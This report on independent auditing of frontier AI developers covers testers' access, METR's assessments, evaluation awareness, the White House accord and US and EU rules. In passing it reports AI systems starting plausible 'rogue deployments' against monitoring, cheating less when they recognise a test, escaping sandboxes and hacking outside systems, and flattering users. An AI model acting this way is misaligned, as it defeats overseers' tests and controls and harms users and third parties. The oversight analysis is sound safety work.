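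Most outside testers can only send requests to a model and read its answers. With more access, they can also read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Some receive a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse dangerous requests, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. The deepest access covers the model's internal workings, its training data and company records. According to Brundage and colleagues, even the best pilots before 2026 offered only some of this, along with a few private documents and one staff interview.

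Testers rarely have more than a few weeks to examine a model, and often only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1. Testers also lose time to low limits on the number of requests and to software faults that appear only after hours of running. Some developers switch to a weaker version of the model when their computers are busy, without telling the testers, who may then underestimate what the model can do.

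A short test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can rule one out. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not set a limit. METR judged that the model was probably in line with earlier trends, based partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

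Special access can spoil a test. To find out whether a developer would notice someone spreading a harmful project across several accounts, testers would have to look like ordinary customers. But posing as customers may break the developer's terms of use, and few testers have legal protection if it does.

### Who controls publication

Contracts between developers and testers are usually confidential, but METR discloses some of its terms. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR had unusual independence. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but lacked the means to protect it well against security measures and monitoring.

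None of the four companies could veto the report, but each could redact its own information. Any company could also have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. METR acknowledged that it relies on good relations with developers and had been slow to contest redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

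Outside testers' access can vary even within one company. Working for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report when they assessed the company's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Another METR team meanwhile worked inside Anthropic on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). That team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and stayed from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

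| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | Their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning; private information about capabilities, use and monitoring | Redact its own information or leave silently |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | The model for ten business days, with visible reasoning; 212 benchmark scores; a questionnaire; one interview | Review and edit METR's summary before METR signed it off |
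| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact the review, though it did neither |
| Study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

METR (2026) still published criticism in May, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey too small and its questions too broad to show much about risk. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, though it receives free use of the models. The need for access does put pressure on METR, because a developer that dislikes a review can refuse to take part in the next one.

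### What METR could verify about Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR's account of its outside test (2026) gives observations as of 23 September, almost seven weeks earlier. METR tested a version it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", so its findings do not cover any changes Anthropic made afterwards.

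METR could use the model, send Anthropic a questionnaire and interview a researcher. It concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but probably could not fully automate AI research. The first conclusion rested mainly on results from a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. METR could check the contest results, but largely had to trust Anthropic for the rest.

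A test of research ability does not answer most questions about safety. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 under a similar agreement in September, it said that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own risk thresholds, and that it had not assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. The UK institute also tested Mythos 5.2, and its results appear in the alignment part of the system card, but neither its test nor METR's was an audit of the company itself.

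Outsiders can also dispute a developer's interpretation of the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for autonomous AI research. He thinks such decisions depend more on impressions than on fixed criteria, although he considers most of the decisions good.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders struggle to settle such disputes partly because developers seldom make claims about risk that are precise enough to verify or refute, and because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Hospital inspectors could at least check whether a patient had received antibiotics within an hour.

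### What eleven weeks inside the company added

METR's longer stay at Anthropic revealed details about how much AI had sped up the company's research, which no test of a model could have shown. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic issued in August. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

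METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement may well have been accurate, as many English hospitals' declarations about their complaints systems were, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

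METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, but did not mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. Progress on messier work may be slower.

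The public cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern in a report about how fast AI is advancing. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR did at least list the important evidence it could not discuss.

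*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) described METR's new position as "employee-like access". However, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

### GPT-4o and Llama 4 in April 2025

Two episodes in April 2025 show that good test results can mislead even when no one is hiding the risks. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

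In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described what had gone wrong. The update had done well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' unease.

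A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the problem. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so user approval was a poor way to detect it, just as patients' satisfaction with Harold Shipman was a poor way to detect his crimes.

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, let some users try new versions early, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the figures looked good. The last change mattered most, because in this case testers had already noticed that something seemed wrong. It is also demanding, because a company must be willing to delay a product when a few people have a vague sense of a problem.

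When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April, it advertised a score that put it second on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena added the public version to the ranking a few days later, and it came 32nd.

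The mistake was treating a result for one version as a result for another. The votes were genuine, and Meta had not completely hidden the difference, since it had disclosed that the advertised score belonged to an experimental chat version.

LMArena changed its rules to require clearer and more reproducible submissions, and released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the study.

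Private testing can raise a score without improving the model. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions, each with some random error in its score, and publishes only the best result. On average, that result will be about two standard errors too high. Disclosing which version was tested would not correct this, since readers would also need to know how many others the developer tried.

### Models that recognise a test

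Hospital staff know when inspectors are present, and AI models can sometimes recognise a test too, from the wording of a task or because the situation seems artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, but if the model behaves better when tested, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Anthropic measures this by examining the model's internal activity during simulated tasks. An investigator looks for signs that the model is treating the situation as a test, and a judge scores each case from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signs are connected to a specific choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the shares that reached this level, as given in the Mythos 5.2 system card:

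| Model | Share of cases scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The choices may have been harmless, so these figures do not mean that Mythos 5.2 concealed bad behaviour in 43% of cases. The main objection in cheema's post is that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. An outside tester who can see only a model's answers could not repeat the measurement, because it requires access to the model's internal workings.

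A rough outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether models would cheat less on a task if the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With that line added, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single added line, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

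The damage to a test depends on how often the model recognises it and how much its behaviour changes as a result. If *a* is the share of test cases that the model recognises, *b* its rate of misbehaviour in those cases and *u* its rate in the others, then

measured rate = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 43% of test cases, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 5.7%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will be 0.5%, even though it behaves just as badly in real use. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

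OpenAI acknowledges the same problem. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it revised the alignment section to say that finding no failures in testing does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It told readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

Developers can make tests more realistic. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model. Developers can also monitor real use. Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1 and found that, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, the model got round a restriction to finish a task. Monitoring avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it finds only what the monitor can recognise, and the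 company controls the records.

Outside testers have caught problems of this kind too. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic disclosed the incident in a system card and rated its severity low. The same card rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity testing had made Anthropic less certain.

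Cotra also warns that developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, to do well on alignment tests. English hospitals similarly learned to meet the targets that determined their star ratings. A model trained this way could pass without recognising that it was being tested.

### What departing staff said in 2026

Some of the most serious warnings in 2026 came from people who had worked at the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, spoke for himself and not the company when he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but he judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate partly supports Coxon's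 view of the scale of the danger.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). Robinson was well placed to know how the company produced these reports, which outsiders rely on.

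Two resignations are not enough to show what a company's culture is like. People who leave may be unusually worried, and Coxon objected partly to building such powerful AI at all, which is separate from whether colleagues follow safety rules. But staff who stay may have reasons to keep quiet, since their jobs and often much of their wealth depend on the company.

A test of the model alone could not have settled who was right. It might have revealed a dangerous ability that the company had overlooked, but not whether an employee had warned about it, whether managers had listened, or whether the company had cut testing short to meet a deadline. The test result also would not have established how careful the company was.

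OpenAI's reply is easier to check than the description "broken". According to the OpenAI system card, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards until the work met them. This supports the reply, but it is again the company's own account. An outsider could ask when the pauses happened, who ordered them and how many requests for a delay managers refused.

In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture. METR conducted interviews at Anthropic later in the year, but for a study of how fast research was moving. After Whorlton Hall, Glynis Murphy suggested that inspectors interview short-term staff who had left. An AI auditor could likewise interview a sample of former staff, including those who had made no public complaint, if their contracts allowed them to talk.

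## The audits AI developers have promised or must undergo

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors. Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) signed the promise with President Donald Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. It has no legal force. Several laws do bind AI developers, but among the main ones only an Illinois law requires an independent audit of the company, starting in 2028.

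### The White House accord

The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI in general. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

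- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix any problems;
- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

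Large companies already check their accounts in much this way. Sending the auditor's reports to the board could prevent a failure like one at Morecambe Bay, where managers had the critical Fielding Report for months before the trust's board saw it. But a company could still pass the reports through its managers first.

The wording about hacking followed a series of incidents. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed cases of models getting out of their test environments.

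The audits proposed by Brundage and colleagues would cover more dangers than the accord names, including the theft of models and harms such as emotional dependence. The accord's phrase "areas like" allows a company to include these, but an auditor hired to assess controls on hacking would have no reason to look at how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager.

### The dates agreed in December

The accord set no deadlines. Within a week, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with members including the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials from the force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the dates below, which Stan took from a White House statement.

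| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The companies will therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditors could begin with existing controls, but they may not know what the company will count as good enough. Even a basic audit takes weeks or months, so the findings will probably not be ready for the January board meetings. At the first review, directors may have to rely mostly on what the company's own staff tell them.

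The auditors' job is also unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of whether a company's controls work. According to the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by testing models, as METR and others already do. To assess the controls, it would have to find out whether the company's monitoring had raised alarms, who read them and what those people did next.

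### What the accord leaves open

The accord defines neither a qualified auditor nor independence. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that a firm could help design a company's controls and then be hired to judge whether they work. American hospital accreditors that sell advice have a similar conflict of interest. The new federal rule limits what they may sell and when, but AI auditors face no such restriction.

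The accord also does not settle what an auditor may see. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 ranged from reading a single internal report to spending eleven weeks inside the company with access to internal data, and either could count as an "independent assessment".

The companies mostly set the standard they are audited against. An auditor is to check that controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. If a company designs its monitoring to review one in every thousand of its models' actions, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as designed, even though it would miss nearly all isolated incidents. English hospitals could similarly declare that they had "systems in place" for handling complaints when the systems were poor. The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, which could give auditors a common standard,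 but one written by the companies under audit.

Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The accord provides for reports to the board committee but not to the public, so a company could keep a critical report private or publish only a favourable summary.

There is no penalty for breaking the promise. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball observes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies for misleading consumers. If a company exaggerated what its auditor had found, the commission would be an obvious agency to investigate it.

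### Critics of the accord

Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI systems. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties to the developer and independent checks on the quality of their work. She also suggests accreditation for assessors where appropriate, which would suit Schellman because it sells accredited AI assessments. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), by another auditor, also calls for rules. Its summary states that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

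Their commercial interest does not make them wrong. A careful audit costs more than a superficial one and is more likely to find something embarrassing, so a company that chooses its own auditor has two reasons to prefer the superficial one. Rules on quality would reduce that temptation, but they could also shut out small non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, which have the rarest technical skills but may lack the certificates that established audit firms hold. Desai accepts that a good audit needs both technical evaluators who understand how models behave and auditors who know how to examine a company's controls and records.

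She cites one attempt to combine them, by the American accountants' body AICPA and the firm AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's information controls, with technical tests of the company's AI agents that auditors repeat every quarter. The repeated tests could catch changes a developer makes after a single audit would have ended.

Critics outside the audit business doubt that self-policing can work. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Better rules for auditors would not answer his objection, because a company with an excellent auditor could still decide that it must keep up with its rivals.

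A case at OpenAI gives this view some support. Duball describes a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the report, executives had also pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor who could read internal messages and ask staff what they had warned about would have had a good chance of finding all this, while one who only tested the finished controls might have missed it.

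A class action against OpenAI in California over the hack may reveal more, because lawyers in an American civil case can usually demand internal documents. The accord gives auditors no such right, but the lawsuit came only after the harm.

### The case for voluntary commitments

The vice president said on the day of the signing that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump mainly argues that the United States is in a race with China that only one country can win, and that restrictions would slow the United States down. He also told reporters that models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. That is true, but it is a better argument for hiring specialists than for letting companies check themselves.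 The British government's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models.

The companies present the accord as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start", and in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* he stresses the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sees no conflict between innovation and safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more cautious, saying that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps in some form, or had previously committed to them. That makes the promises easier to keep, but they may change what the companies do less than they seem to.

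Speed is a better argument for the accord. The companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, while the first compulsory audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away. Methods for testing alignment are also unsettled, so a law that fixed the tests now could lock in poor ones. The early audits could show lawmakers what works. The signatories accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

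But lawmakers can learn from the audits only if they know the auditors' methods and findings, and the companies have not promised to publish either. Like voluntary hospital accreditation, the accord covers only organisations that join, and Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers have not signed it. A signatory could also drop its auditor after a bad report without breaking any law.

### State laws in Illinois, California and New York

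Illinois's SB 315 was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed it in July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Developers covered by the law will have to accept an audit even if they expect to do badly.

Annual audits also let an auditor check whether last year's problems remain, as the Norwegian sepsis inspectors did when they returned. But the usefulness of a compulsory audit still depends on the standard it applies. If the auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own safety policy, a company with a vague policy will pass more easily than one with a strict policy that it sometimes breaks. Companies would then have a reason to promise less.

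California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but not independent audits. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside assessors. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

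These frameworks resemble the self-declarations that let Mid Staffordshire pass its annual checks. The Californian law offers some protection against false declarations by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it has removed and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions.

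Developers in California must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers.

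Incident reports can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, as Morecambe Bay's list of serious incidents did for Monitor. But a state receives reports only of incidents that a company has noticed and classed as serious, which the Nottingham hospital trust often failed to do. A short reporting deadline does not help with the rest, because it starts only once the company has identified a serious incident.

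The fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity or losing customers who want a compliant supplier.

### The European code of practice

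The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for one violation.

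The code is more specific about practical details than the White House accord. Signatories must test a model themselves and also have independent evaluators test it for serious risks. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and proper security for confidential information. Developers must give them adequate access, information and time. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, twice what METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the same tests next time.

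A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluators. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also lets developers benefit from the shortage. A developer that offered poor terms might qualify because no suitable evaluators applied.

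Signatories send the results to the EU's AI Office, along with any available reports from outside evaluators or an explanation of why there were none. The public may receive only a summary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed the code's safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code's outside checks are still tests of models, so an evaluator could do everything the code requires without learning whether managers had ignored a warning. The table compares the arrangements on this and other points.

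| Arrangement | Legal force | Outside check on the developer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law | Annual independent audit | 2028 |
| California SB 53 | State law | None required; the company reports how far it used outside evaluators | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State law | Oversight by a state office; no outside audit required | January 2027 |
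| European code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Independent tests of models, with exceptions | Published July 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

### Federal legislation

A federal law could replace these state rules or extend them to the whole country. Under one proposal before Congress in June 2026, the government would license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that would check AI developers. Licensing could settle who is qualified, and the government could withdraw a licence from a body that did the work badly. Licensing alone would not remove the pressure to please clients. CMS approves the organisations that accredit American hospitals, but the hospitals still choose and pay them.

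OpenAI published its own plan for a national system on 2 June. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls it "reverse federalism" because it would turn recent and pending state laws into a federal standard. She notes that it appeared in the same week as the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about frontier AI should come through democratic processes, and that the federal government has resources no company can match, such as classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence. These would help an auditor judge whether a model could assist with a weapon. A private firm may lack the knowledge or legal permission to test this.

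None of this had produced a law when the companies signed the accord. Duball reported at the end of September that Congress was deadlocked and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and called consensus "elusive". Members of Congress have also tried to override state AI laws. If they succeed before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

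## Proposals for who should audit AI developers, with what access and at whose expense

Under the White House accord, the six companies choose and pay their auditors and decide what the auditors may see. The most detailed alternative is a proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, the lead author, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Other proposals would give the job to licensed private firms, insurers, government inspectors or the companies' own internal auditors.

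### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, the software around them, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its chips may have trained a model the auditor has never seen. Governance covers who approves a release and whether staff cut corners. Examining it also helps an auditor decide how far to trust a document, based on who wrote it and under what pressure.

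An audit of the public product alone could miss the largest risk. A company might put strong safeguards on its chatbot but poorly protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

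The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level indicates how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
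| AAL-2, moderate | Months; all safeguards removable; sample logs, decision records and staff interviews | The company's own tests hold up, and it followed its release rules in this case | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
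| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the chips themselves | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. METR's later stay at Anthropic was about as long as an AAL-2 audit and included some of the same access, but it covered the speed of research, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

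They do not consider the top two levels feasible yet. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they call both dates uncertain. Auditors would first need reliable ways to track what a company's chips are doing and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Until then, audits can do little for anyone who suspects a company of lying, because auditors at AAL-1 take the company's statements largely at face value and those at AAL-2 still assume that it is not actively deceiving them.

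### Access to records and staff

Under the proposal, auditors could read incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs, and interview staff about anything the documents leave unclear. They would also test versions of a model without its safeguards. The company could not watch the tests or train its models on them.

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored laptops. They also borrow the idea of a "clean team" from company mergers, whose members may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would give them a conflict of interest.

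If a company still refuses to hand something over without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending such disputes to an arbitrator with binding powers. It also proposes letting auditors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a company could not pass an audit by withholding documents.

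Sometimes the organisation under audit doesn't hold the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer to extract data from its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide complete data on time, which delayed later audits. A hospital or bank that uses a frontier model would have the same difficulty, so Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require developers to share information with auditors of their customers' systems.

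### Findings that expire

AI companies change their products so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose matching the timing of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tools would monitor the public product continuously.

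Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings. If one of them changed materially, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. This would have prevented the mistake over Llama 4, where readers took one version's score for another's.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult. If every small update counted, a company that updated its product weekly would rarely hold a valid certificate, but if only new models counted, the company could relax a safety filter and keep its certificate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on which changes should count.

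### A body to audit the auditors

Careless or compliant auditors could still formally follow all these rules. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, for example by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could also fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

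The body would be a private non-profit, partly so that it could pay more than governments do, but governments would approve its standards. Several governments could appoint board members, many from outside AI and auditing, to stop any one government or industry from controlling it. Creating such a body requires legislation, which could take years. Pressure from customers, investors and insurers might serve in the meantime, though Brundage and colleagues expect its effect to be limited.

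They do not settle who should pay for audits. An AAL-3 audit would need funding from outside the audited company, but for the lower levels they call only for urgent research into alternatives to company funding, with progress by the end of 2026.

### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. In banking, for instance, a government could set a minimum level of access to credit. Developers would choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services. The regulators would compete for business, but not over how well they serve the public, because each would have to achieve the same outcomes to keep its licence.

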